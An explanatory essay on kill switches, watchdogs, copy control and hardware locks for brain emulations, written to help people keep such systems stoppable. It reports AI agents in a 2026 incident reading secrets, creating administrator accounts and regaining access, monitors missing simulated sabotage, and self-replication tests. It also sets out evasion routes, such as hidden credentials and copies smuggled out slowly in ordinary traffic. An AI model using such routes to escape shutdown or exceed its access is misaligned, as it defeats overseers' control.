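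It is uncertain how much harm isolation would do. The Conversation's *Silicon soul the vain dream of electronic immortality* describes experiments in which the psychologist Donald Hebb paid students to lie down day and night, wearing glasses, gloves and helmets that blocked most sensation. Most gave up after two or three days, when they could no longer think coherently and had begun to see and hear things that weren't there. The article concludes that an uploaded brain would go insane without an artificial body.

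That claim goes further than the evidence allows. The students were confined and probably bored, as well as deprived of sensation, and each could have contributed to their distress. The evidence is also narrower than the number of citations suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Sandberg and Bostrom on the effects of deprivation, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite one study from 1966.

The students could also feel the bed, their breathing and their hunger. An emulation whose operators had cut off every input would feel none of these, and no human volunteer has ever been in that position. It might be much worse than Hebb's experiments, or it might be tolerable for a while, particularly if the operators kept the signals from the emulation's internal organs steady.

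If an operator disables the body of an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed at six in the evening and comes back at nine the next morning, the emulation will have spent 15,000 hours, or about 20 months, without sight, sound or touch. Anyone who disables the body of a fast emulation should therefore also pause the emulation, or at least slow it down.

Operators could also move the emulation to a simulated body in a quiet room with no outside connection. It could walk around, look out of a simulated window and talk to the operators if they allowed it. The move would be easy to arrange because the emulation's bodies are interchangeable, which is also why the body is a poor switch. This would be a reasonable way to hold the engineer during an investigation, although he could still plan and could influence the world through anyone who talked to him. It would not relieve the teacher's pain.

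### A robot that contains everything

A robot body works as a switch when it contains the host hardware, its power supply and the only saved state. Cutting the power then stops the emulation, and no computer elsewhere can take over. If the robot's storage survives, the emulation is paused and loses some memory. Destroying the storage as well deletes the emulation.

No such robot could carry a human emulation today, and nobody knows how small the necessary computer could become. Zanichelli and colleagues note that published estimates for the human brain run from 10^15 to 10^30 calculations per second, because researchers do not know how much biological detail matters. A single leading AI chip can reach about the lowest of these speeds. But the lowest storage estimate is 5 × 10^15 bits, or 625 terabytes, and one of the largest current chips has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the emulation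 would take more than 2,000 of them.

One of the largest experiments, a simplified simulation on the scale of the human brain cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, used 14,000 graphics processors. If each draws 300 watts, they need 4.2 megawatts, which would empty a 70-kilowatt-hour electric car battery in one minute. Custom chips might use much less, since Sandberg and Bostrom mention a climate-modelling study in which they needed about a hundredth of the power. With the same saving, the battery would last an hour and 40 minutes, though the robot would still have to carry the battery and all the chips. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a smaller machine is physically possible, but early human emulations will almost certainly run in large computer clusters.

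If engineers eventually build a self-contained robot, someone would still have to reach its switch. Because the robot carries its own power, turning off the building's electricity would not stop it, and a strong or fast one could walk away. A radio-controlled switch would let people stop it from a distance, as long as the receiver worked. A sudden power cut could also injure people, for instance if the robot was carrying a patient downstairs. Its designers could add a small independent controller to put the patient down and sit the robot on the floor after the main computers stop. The robot would also need tight limits on its network connections, since a copy of the emulation's state on another computer could be run after the robot was switched off.

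The greatest loss is the backup, because if the only saved state is in the robot, a house fire can kill the emulation as permanently as it would kill a person. Its builders could keep several earlier states in the same body to help undo a fault like the teacher's, but the fire would destroy them all. The emulation would also lose the protection of a data centre, where another machine takes over when one breaks down. Its owners could not run extra copies or send it across the world as a file, and the robot's battery and cooling would limit how fast the emulation could run.

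Some emulations might willingly accept these losses. Linssen and Lemmens quote Anders Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computers running an emulation can erase or change it, and that the emulation may have no control over the hardware it depends on. They suggest that a self-contained body could be comforting. Such a body would also make the emulation much harder to stop for a keyholder in another city than for someone standing next to it.

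This design would best suit an emulation that works among people at human speed, such as the teacher if her builders repaired her and she returned to a classroom. The engineer's employer has little reason to choose it, because the company wants him to run at 100 times human speed and survive a hardware failure. The company would keep him in a data centre, so a switch that could stop him would have to act on the machines there.

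## An external switch on the machines that run the emulation

The engineer's employer owns the data centre, so it can stop him without going near a robot. It can halt his program, cut its network connection or turn off the electricity. Any competent system administrator can do these things on a machine they know about. It is harder to do them in the right order and to override the equipment that normally keeps a program running when something fails.

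### Halting, isolating and cutting the power

Halting the program is the most precise method. Thousands of chips each hold part of the emulation's state *x*, and the supervising software signals them all to stop after the same time step. If some stopped at step *t* and others at *t*+1, the saved state would be a mixture that the emulation was never in, and nobody knows how the emulation would behave if resumed from it. Once the chips stop, the operators can save the state without hurrying. The lowest published estimate of its size is 625 terabytes, which a storage system that writes a terabyte per second could save in just over ten minutes.

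Isolating the network needs no cooperation from the program and is faster, because a firewall can block traffic in well under a second. But the emulation keeps running, and the operators lock themselves out unless they have a separate network for controlling the machines.

Cutting the power stops the emulation even if it has taken over the software. It also erases anything the operators have not saved and stops every other program on the same machines. The keyholder needs an emergency switch that disconnects the backup batteries and generators as well as the mains, because the batteries take over at once when the mains is cut and the generators start soon afterwards.

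For the engineer, a sensible order would be:

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off automatic restart | Replacement copies | The running copy, with all its access |
| Isolate the network | Action beyond the isolated machines | The running copy, still thinking, and any programs it has placed elsewhere |
| Halt the program | The emulation's thought and experience | Its latest state in working memory |
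| Save and lock the state | Unauthorised restarts from that file | A file from which the keyholder can resume it |
| Cut the power, if halting fails | Everything on those machines | Older saved states on disk |

The first three steps should take seconds. For the teacher, who has no access to anything, the operators should halt the program first, because taking any other step first would prolong her pain.

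OpenAI shut down its test agents in this way in July 2026, although language-model agents are a different kind of system. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began halting the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. The same delay would give the engineer 23 days. Staff blocked outgoing network traffic on 20 July, and by 23 July they had reported that all runs of that family of models were shut down. On 29 July they shut down another version they had since identified.

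Halting the agents did not remove what they had built. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 file repositories they had used to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running on another model had found key material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access. The engineer could likewise leave spare passwords and scheduled programs that keep working while he is paused.

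### Watchdog timers

Unlike an ordinary kill switch, which someone has to press, a watchdog timer acts automatically when a signal stops arriving. In many machines the timer is a hardware counter that runs down towards zero, and a working program keeps resetting it. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the machine.

A watchdog for an emulation would have to pause the emulation instead of restarting it. The signal would have to come from the keyholder, because the engineer could easily imitate a signal from a machine he looks after. Each signal would also need a fresh number and a digital signature, or the engineer could record an old one and replay it. Designers could build the same check into the chips as a hardware lock.

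The two designs fail in opposite ways. A switch that someone must press fails by leaving a dangerous emulation running. The keyholder may be asleep, the connection may be down, or the people on duty may decide that nothing serious is happening. The last happened with OpenAI's alert of 27 June. Responders had traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

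A watchdog stops the emulation when the keyholder's signal stops arriving, so a broken cable or the keyholder's illness will shut down a harmless emulation. Its major advantage is that the engineer cannot prevent a shutdown by cutting the keyholder's connection, as he could with a switch that must be pressed. However, anyone who wants to stop an emulation only has to block the signal.

Designers can reduce false stops by waiting for several missed signals. Suppose that the keyholder's computer sends *N* signals a year, that each has a chance *p* of getting lost, and that the watchdog stops the emulation after *k* losses in a row. If the losses are independent, the number of false stops each year is roughly

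*N* × *p*^*k*

If a signal is sent every ten seconds and one in a thousand is lost, stopping after a single loss gives about 3,150 false stops a year. Waiting for two losses in a row gives about three a year, and waiting for three gives one in roughly 300 years. Waiting for three delays the stop by about 30 seconds, or 50 minutes for the engineer. Real losses are not independent, because a broken cable blocks every signal. The designers would therefore also need a second route for the signal.

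A watchdog still depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. A computer that sends the signal automatically will keep sending it while the engineer quietly copies passwords. If a person has to renew the signal every hour, they will probably soon do so out of habit.

OpenAI is working on a compromise in which software would end a test if staff did not respond to an alert within a short time. The timer would start only after an alert, so an ordinary network fault would not stop the test. A dangerous program would no longer keep running while a keyholder slept.

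The choice between a watchdog and a button depends on whether it is worse to shut down an emulation needlessly or to fail to shut it down when necessary. A watchdog suits the engineer, who has access to many other people's machines. If the teacher's builders repaired her and she returned to work with no access beyond her classroom, a button would be enough.

### Why there may be no single plug

In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that no red button exists for AI, because the strongest systems run across many computers. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) adds that companies spread these computers over data centres around the world, with backup systems that preserve the work during an outage. But Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill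 switch’ could shut internet* that stopping AI in one building could be "trivially easy". Both claims can be true, because a company that can stop a program in one building may also have to stop it in others.

A fast emulation is easier to locate than a large AI service. Its processors can be up to 300 kilometres apart at human speed, but only 3 kilometres apart at 100 times human speed and 300 metres apart at 1,000 times. The company could spread the engineer's running copy more widely only by slowing him down or accepting delays between parts of his brain. He is therefore probably in one building at any one moment, and the power to that building can be cut.

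An emulation can restart after someone pulls the switch, because large computing systems use software that keeps a set number of copies of a program running. If the company has set that number to one and an operator kills the engineer's program, the software starts him again from the latest saved state. The operator has to change the number to zero before killing the program.

A standby site in another city makes matters worse. Its computers monitor a regular signal from the main site and start the emulation if the signal stops, which is the opposite of what a watchdog does. If the keyholder isolates the main site without warning the standby site, two copies of the engineer may be running, one isolated and the other fully connected.

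Redundancy makes the emulation more reliable for users but harder for the keyholder to stop, because one working site is enough to keep it running. Suppose that any one of three sites can run the emulated engineer, and each is out of action 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are out together for about half a minute a year. To stop him, the keyholder must succeed at every site. If each attempt independently works 99 times in 100, the keyholder succeeds at all three sites about 97 times in 100. With fifty sites, the keyholder succeeds at all of them about 60 times in 100.

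An emulation is easier to stop than an AI agent in one respect, because it can't switch to a substitute model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, points out that an agent consists of a language model and a small program called a harness, which directs the model's work. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to another company's, so he thinks that only shutting down the whole internet would be sure to stop the agent. The engineer's memories and aims are in his own state, so another program could continue his plan but could not be him. A keyholder who controls every copy of that state can stop him without shutting down the internet. Copies on unlisted machines would remain a problem.

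### What AI companies do now

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most AI laboratories have different ways of shutting down their systems, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). Most published methods combine a monitor with people who can stop the work.

OpenAI's monitors examine the written reasoning and actions of its models. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a useful default because staff don't need to confirm the danger before pausing. But if both stages took the full half hour, the engineer would have 100 hours of his own time to act. If he needed only 40 hours to do serious harm, he would have to run at less than 40 times human speed for staff to pause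 him in time. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown and eventually aimed to have fully autonomous procedures for severe problems.

Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether monitors can detect sabotage. According to figures cited by Axios, Anthropic's monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The attacks were specially designed, so the figures do not show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misconduct. But they suggest that a company should not rely on a fast switch connected to a single monitor.

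MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Used on the emulated engineer, it would isolate him from the systems where he uses those credentials, but he would go on thinking. MuleSoft claims that the stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it. OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts, which gives some reason to doubt that claim.

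US lawmakers have proposed making some of these abilities mandatory. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut a system down completely, according to Lieu's office. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. A law for emulations would also need to require the ability to pause an emulation without losing its state, because a full shutdown might otherwise amount to deleting it.

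### When people need the emulation

Writers on AI safety have identified six properties that make a system hard to unplug. It may gain power quickly, hide its danger, have spare parts, defend itself, multiply, or become something that people depend on. An emulation could have all of them. Running 1,000 times faster than a human brain, it can do a month's work during a 43-minute meeting, and its colleagues may see only a friendly co-worker. Its owners' backups and standby machines serve as spare parts. If they are pleased with its work, they will probably run more copies, until every department relies on one. It could defend itself without weapons by hiring a lawyer, talking to a journalist or trying to persuade the keyholder.

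Dependence is likely to come first, because it can develop without anyone intending harm. The engineer only has to work well. His colleagues stop learning how the network works because he always answers within a second. The company dismisses the people who used to do his job, and customers build their own services on the ones he maintains. After a few years, switching him off would also shut down much of the company.

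Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *h* the harm that stopping the emulation would prevent if it is, and *c* the cost of stopping. The keyholder should stop the emulation if *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. If stopping would prevent $10 million of harm and cost $100,000, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. If dependence on the emulation raises the cost to $5 million, the chance has to be above 50 per cent, so the keyholder must wait for much stronger evidence even though the emulation is no safer.

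AI services already give some idea of how disruptive a shutdown could be. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt businesses, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most because they tend to rely on the same few models. After a shutdown at Anthropic in June, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that people had always known they depended on American technology but had never quite felt what it was like to face the kill switch.

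The owner also loses money by shutting the emulation down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off products that earn them money and have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs. OpenAI did stop all training and use of the model behind the July attack, but that was an internal research model with no customers, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do with a product it relies on for revenue. A keyholder outside the company would be under less financial pressure but would still be exposed to complaints from customers.

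The owner can keep *c* low by preparing for the emulation's absence. Human staff can practise its work, and simple conventional programs can keep essential services going for a few hours. Another copy of the same engineer is the wrong replacement, even if it is the cheapest, because it would probably share his plan. A copy of the teacher from the same scan and model would share her fault. Operators can also begin with a milder step than a pause, such as slowing the emulation to human speed or taking away its power to change files. Either would disrupt work less than a full stop and give the investigators more time.

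Money matters less when people love the emulation. Suppose the teacher's builders repair her and her daughter talks to her every evening. A shutdown could feel to the daughter like a second death. She might beg the keyholder to wait, go to court or hide a saved state. But she may also be the first to notice that her mother has changed, and she will report it only if she trusts the operators to use a pause to help her mother. The operators could promise in advance not to delete the saved state, explain what would justify a pause, and let her be present when they resume the emulation.

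### What regular drills would test

A company that has never used its switch does not know whether it works. In a drill, the keyholder would pause the emulation without special preparation. The staff would then check that they had found every running copy, that no standby site had started another, and that no program the emulation had left behind was still acting for it. They would also measure the time from alarm to stop, because that time limits how fast the emulation can safely run.

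Resuming the emulation is as important as stopping it. If the saved state is damaged, the emulation is lost or, at best, has to be restored from an older backup. Operators should therefore test the storage and restart system with an artificial workload of the same size before they risk a person's only recent state. A keyholder who has seen many successful restarts will also hesitate less in an emergency.

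Some drills should begin with the alarm, because a warning may never reach the person with the switch. OpenAI found that an internal team had noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. The company now plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. A drill at three in the morning would show whether those people answer the phone, and whether anyone else has the authority to act if they do not.

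Other drills should leave the emulation off long enough to show who depends on it. A one-minute pause may go unnoticed, but a day's pause might reveal that the hospital's backup staff no longer know the procedure. Operators could start with an hour and lengthen the pauses as they fix the problems they find. They should get the emulation's agreement where possible, since it misses time with other people during every drill.

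A company needs about 300 drills without a failure, or nearly six years of weekly tests, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a switch fails less than once in 100 uses. Even then, the drills show only how reliable the switch is when the emulation doesn't interfere. The emulated engineer would learn from each drill how the switch works and how long the staff take, so the company should keep the switch's passwords and controls on a separate system that he does not maintain, and pay outside specialists to attack it as he might.

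## Copies on other machines

Even a well-tested kill switch stops only the machines it is connected to. On general-purpose hardware, an emulation is a program and a set of files, so anyone with both and a large enough computer can start it somewhere else. The engineer's employer can pause him in its own data centre without affecting a copy of him in another country. This is the main objection to the kill switch, and making the switch faster or more reliable would not resolve it.

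### How copies get onto other machines

A copy can reach another machine because the emulation sends itself there, because an outsider steals it, or because its owner puts it there. The off switch can fail in all three cases, but only the first requires the emulation to be hostile.

To escape, the engineer needs access to his own files, a network connection, a computer that he has rented or broken into, and the software that simulates his body and surroundings. His job gives him much of this. Copying himself would leave the original in place, so his employer would find nothing missing. Whether an emulation would want to copy itself depends partly on the donor.

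Tests on AI systems give some idea of whether software can manage the practical steps of copying itself to other machines, although a brain emulation is a different kind of system. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best success rate in controlled tests of self-replication skills rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent in summer 2025. The tests were simplified, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

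A thief can copy an emulation without its help, and it may never learn of the theft. Hanson (1994) warned in *If Uploads Come First* that pirates who stole one copy of a person might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves in hidden places. The teacher would be a tempting target once her builders had repaired her, since pirates could sell her lessons. She would probably be the one who most wanted the kill switch to reach her stolen copies, but the keyholder would not know where they were. Pirates could also take last month's backup, which has the same skills, from an archive without disturbing the running copy.

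Owners keep backups in other cities so that a fire cannot destroy the emulation, and they run extra copies to earn money. Hanson describes an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to a new copy whenever it could earn enough to make its life worth living. If lenders pay for the hardware, she keeps copying until wages fall to the lowest she would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers may then be copies of her.

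Suppose the teacher's owner licenses copies of her to 200 schools, and after several years the same slow error in the model begins to confuse all the copies. The keyholder has to stop 200 copies on other people's computers, in several countries. If that takes a day, the copies may together experience up to 200 days of confusion. Some schools will also have made backups and forgotten about them. An accurate list of copies would solve most of this problem, but it would not include stolen copies.

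### How large an emulation is

How easily copies spread depends on the size of the files and the computing power needed to run them. Both depend on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives estimates for a human brain at several levels of detail:

| What the model represents | Storage (terabytes) | Calculations per second at human speed |
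|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity in each small part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| The above, with the chemicals of metabolism | 1,000,000 | 10^25 |
| The above, with proteins | 10,000,000 | 10^26 |
| Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

The figure for spiking neurons allows 8 bytes for each of 10^15 connections, four to record which cells are connected and four to record the connection's current state. The electrical model divides the neurons' branches into 10^15 short compartments and stores ten one-byte variables for each, for a total of 10,000 terabytes.

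Sandberg and Bostrom expected human emulation before the middle of the century if simulating the brain at the electrical level is detailed enough, so 10 petabytes is a reasonable file size to assume. If emulations must also simulate metabolism, the file is 100 times larger and running it takes 1,000 times as much computing. Those requirements would make copies harder to store and run on other machines, which would help a keyholder trying to shut an emulation down.

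Sandberg and Bostrom considered processing speed a more serious obstacle to running an emulation than storage, and Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, also treated processing as the computing requirement. Zanichelli and colleagues later considered memory and the links between processors the main obstacles.

Memory is the bottleneck only if fairly simple neurons are good enough. An emulation with spiking neurons would need about 1,000 of today's leading AI chips for the calculations but nearly 28,000 to hold its state. The more detailed electrical model would need about 35,000 chips for memory and 10 million for the calculations.

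### How long a copy takes to send

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A ten-petabyte file is 8 × 10^16 bits. Sending it at 100 gigabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. At 10 terabits per second, it takes 8,000 seconds, or just over two hours.

| Size of the emulation | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 gigabits per second | At 10 terabits per second |
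|---|---|---|---|
| 625 terabytes, a low published estimate | 58 days | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 petabytes | 2.5 years | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 1,000 petabytes | 254 years | 2.5 years | 9 days |

A nine-day transfer gives the operators a good chance to intervene, because a data centre does not normally send 10 petabytes to an unfamiliar address. They could also limit all outgoing traffic to 1 gigabit per second using equipment that the engineer does not maintain. But a standby site in another city needs a fast connection to stay up to date, and a thief who gains control of that site can use the same connection.

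The engineer could also make the transfer less obvious. Much of his file records how his neurons are connected, which changes slowly, so he could send that part over several months among the company's ordinary traffic and send the rest at the end. If he instead sent a single saved state over nine days, the copy would start nine days out of date. At a speed-up of 100, it would lack his last two and a half years of experience, but it could still carry out a plan he had made before the state was saved.

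Someone with access to the building could carry a copy out on disks instead of sending it over the network. A 10-petabyte emulation would fit on 334 disks of 30 terabytes each, and a van could take them to another city in an afternoon.

The scan data are much harder to steal. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete set of electron microscope images of a human brain would take up about a billion terabytes, which would take 25 years to send at 10 terabits per second. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the data can reach an exabyte, or a million terabytes, even for small mammalian brains. But a thief has little reason to take the images if the builders have kept the emulation's original state, because that state is no larger than any other saved state.

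### When a stored copy becomes dangerous

A stored copy cannot think or act, so it cannot harm others until someone runs it. If the chips cost $40,000 each, the 28,000 now needed for an emulation with spiking neurons would cost about $1.1 billion. A thief who rented the chips at $3 each per hour could run the emulation for about 12 hours with $1 million. On these rough figures, most criminals probably could not afford to run a human emulation for long.

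The chips must also be close together to avoid delays between parts of the brain. Criminals often take over thousands of home computers to send spam, but those computers would be nearly useless for running an emulation because they could not exchange signals fast enough.

A thief can save money by running the copy slowly. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a simplified network with about as many neurons as a human brain on 27 processors, and one second of simulated activity took 50 days to compute. His program saved memory by regenerating the connections whenever it needed them, which an emulation of a particular person could not do. At that speed, the engineer would need nearly 12,000 years to experience one day, so the copy would be hardly more dangerous than a stored file.

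However, the file will still work when computers are cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 that the amount of memory a dollar buys was growing tenfold every 4.8 years. If that continued, a cluster that costs $1 billion when the thief takes the file would cost $1 million about 14 years later. The 2008 trend is a poor guide to prices decades later, but even at half the pace, the same drop would take only about 29 years.

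Better software could make a stolen copy affordable to run sooner. Izhikevich designed a model neuron that reproduces most of the firing patterns of the standard detailed model with about a hundredth of the calculation. It may leave out details that matter to a person's memory or character, so a careful owner might refuse to use it, but a thief who only wanted the copy to work as a network engineer might not care. Such shortcuts would reduce calculation more than memory, so they would help most if emulations would otherwise need detailed neuron models.

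### The odds of stopping every copy

Suppose that there are *n* running copies and the keyholder has a probability *p* of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the probability of stopping them all is

*p*^*n*

With *p* = 0.95 and 20 copies, this is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent.

| Number of copies | Chance of stopping them all if each attempt works 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|
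| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 5 | 77 per cent |
| 20 | 36 per cent |
| 100 | 0.6 per cent |

To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 20 copies, the keyholder would need each attempt to work about 99.7 per cent of the time.

Real attempts to stop the copies will not be independent, which can help or hurt the keyholder. If all 20 copies belong to one company and obey the same stop command, the command may work on every copy or on none. The chance of stopping them all is then 95 per cent instead of 36 per cent, but a failure leaves 20 copies running instead of one or two. Copies of the same person also tend to think alike, so investigators who find one hiding place may be able to guess the others. The engineer's original copy remembers everything up to the moment he copied himself, so he could tell investigators where he meant to go, if he is willing.

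Now suppose the keyholder has only enough staff to reach 19 of the 20 sites, chosen at random. Each copy still has a 95 per cent chance of a visit, but the chance of stopping them all is zero. Stopping one copy can also warn the rest. If the first attempt works 95 per cent of the time and each of the others only 80 per cent because those copies have started to hide, the chance of stopping all 20 falls to about 1.4 per cent. The keyholder can avoid giving a warning by finding every copy first and stopping them all at the same moment, but the copies will keep running during the search.

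One survivor is enough to start again. Suppose that the keyholder searches repeatedly and each surviving copy makes one more between searches. On average, each round multiplies the number of copies by

2 × (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95, the number falls by nine tenths each round, from 20 to two and then to an average of 0.2. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for an imperfect switch. But the survivors are likely to be the copies that are hardest to find. If the keyholder can stop only 40 per cent of them in each round, their number grows by a fifth. The result also depends on speed, because someone with a 10-terabit connection can send a new copy in two hours, while investigators may need weeks to get permission to search a foreign data centre. The main limit on the copies would then be the supply of machines that can run them.

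The keyholder may not know how many copies there are. Two teams could estimate the number by searching separately and comparing their lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds 18 copies, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 18 × 15 / 12, or 22.5. The teams have found 21 different copies between them, so one or two are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if some copies are so well hidden that both teams are likely to miss them.

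Stored copies are harder to find than running ones, because a disk in a cupboard uses no power and sends no messages. A keyholder might eventually be confident that no copy of the engineer is running, but could hardly prove that every saved state is gone. Pausing every running copy is therefore a more realistic aim than deleting every file. Deletion would also raise questions about the moral standing of the copies.

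### Computer security, openness and timing

An emulation that can steal computing time isn't limited to the number of copies it can afford. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) therefore argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if people can enforce their property rights in computing time, but think it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

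The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is evidence that software can take over other people's machines, but it is weaker evidence that computing time is easy to steal on the scale an emulation needs. The owner of 28,000 chips will soon notice if someone else is using them, whereas a stolen password does its owner no harm until someone uses it. The danger grows as an emulation needs fewer chips, because a thief could then run it on a small share of a large cluster.

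Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to whether researchers should publish their methods and software. They think openness would make emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and might make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open research because there are some arguments that adequate security is possible.

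Keeping the emulation software secret seems to do little extra to keep the kill switch effective. A thief would need both the software and a saved state to run a copy, and publishing the software does not release anyone's saved state. A thief who can remove 10 petabytes of state from a data centre can probably take the much smaller program as well. Outside experts can look for security holes only if they can read the software. The keyholder's best protection is to guard the saved states, and lock them against copying where possible, whether or not the program is public.

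Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Early emulations would fill whole data centres, so few people could run a stolen copy, and most of them would be easy to identify. If emulation came decades later, a file stolen in the first week might run in thousands of places.

This is a good argument about hardware, but nobody can choose an early date. If brain data remain the main obstacle, the first human emulation may well arrive when computers are already fast and cheap. Hurrying the brain research would help it arrive sooner, but would leave less time to make the computers secure. An early arrival would also not permanently remove the risk from theft, since a file stolen while computing was expensive could be run once it was cheap.

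Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. That might prevent copies of one person from dominating, as they do in Hanson's example of the lawyers. Keyholders would also have more files to protect.

### Whether a rogue emulation would be visible

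Wong is much less worried, because he expects unusual power use and hardware purchases to reveal a rogue emulation. He makes an exception for emulations in the world's few very large data centres, but says that those are constantly monitored.

Wong is probably right about early emulations outside such data centres. If each chip draws a kilowatt, 28,000 chips need 28 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Few organisations could buy that many chips or connect them to the electricity grid without attracting attention.

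His exception matters, however, because early emulations could run almost nowhere except in large data centres, where operators expect customers to use a lot of power. The operators can measure electricity and heat, and they know whether a customer has paid, but they can't tell from this whether a program is a brain emulation or a weather forecast. If the engineer rented machines through a company with an ordinary name, his power use would look normal. Monitoring would have to identify the program as well as measure its power use.

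The argument also becomes weaker as computers improve. Suppose that the energy needed to run the same emulation halves every two years, through better chips or better software:

| Years after the first emulation | Power for one copy at human speed | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 megawatts | More than 20,000 American homes |
| 13 | 280 kilowatts | A large supermarket |
| 27 | 2.8 kilowatts | An electric kettle |
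| 40 | 28 watts | A laptop |

Progress could be much slower than this, but the last row is physically possible, since a human brain uses even less. Hanson imagines an emulation in a body 7 millimetres tall that uses 16 watts and runs about 260 times faster than a person. That would take nanomechanical computers, which nobody has built. Copies would become hard to find by their power use long before then. A copy that uses as much power as a supermarket could run in a medium-sized company's server room, and an electricity company would not investigate one that uses as much as a kettle.

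Power use could reveal a large number of copies even after it could no longer reveal a single copy running at human speed. Wong points out that millions of copies would be expensive to power and maintain, even if each one were cheap. At 2.8 kilowatts each, a million copies would need 2.8 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Power use could also reveal a single copy running at an enormous speed-up, because the power needed rises roughly in proportion to speed. A single copy at human speed could stay hidden until it had the resources to make more.

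Power use would also be a poorer clue once emulations were common. If a company lawfully ran 500 copies of the teacher, one stolen copy of the engineer running at human speed would add 0.2 per cent to its electricity use. To find him, inspectors would have to check which emulations the company was running and whether it had permission to run them.

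## Hardware locks that tie an emulation to approved machines

The main solution to the copying problem is a hardware lock, a device or chip feature that lets an emulation run only on approved machines or only with current permission. With a good enough lock, the keyholder would not need to find every copy, because most of them could not run.

Nobody has built a lock for an emulation, but researchers have studied similar locks for AI chips, mainly as a way to enforce export controls and possible treaties. Their findings apply fairly well to emulations, because these locks act on the chip and emulations may well run on the same kind of chip.

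### Hardware built like a brain

Neuromorphic hardware has circuits that behave like neurons and synapses, so it does not have to calculate their activity step by step. The 2015 paper *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* describes an extreme version in which billions of tiny artificial neurons are physically wired together in the pattern of the donor's brain.

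In such a machine, the wiring stores the emulation's connections, and a small memory element at each artificial synapse stores that synapse's strength. The emulation is protected only because the stored data fit no other kind of machine, as the hardware does not check for permission. The owner stops the emulation by cutting the power. If the memory elements keep their values, the emulation loses its latest activity but keeps its long-term memories.

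This protection lasts only while no ordinary computer can simulate the hardware fast enough. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper, argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, whereas a duplicate also has the same relevant physical properties and causes. That difference might matter for consciousness, but a thief who wants a working network engineer needs only the mathematical structure, because it is enough to reproduce what the engineer does.

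Suppose that the special hardware runs an emulation *A* times more cheaply than ordinary computers do, and that ordinary computers become ten times cheaper every *d* years. They will match the special hardware's original cost after

*d* × log₁₀(*A*)

years. If *A* is 1,000 and *d* is 5, the barrier lasts 15 years. It may be useless from the start if the owner runs the emulation fast. For the same money, a thief could run the engineer on ordinary computers at a thousandth of the owner's speed, so if the owner runs him at 1,000 times human speed, the stolen copy runs at human speed.

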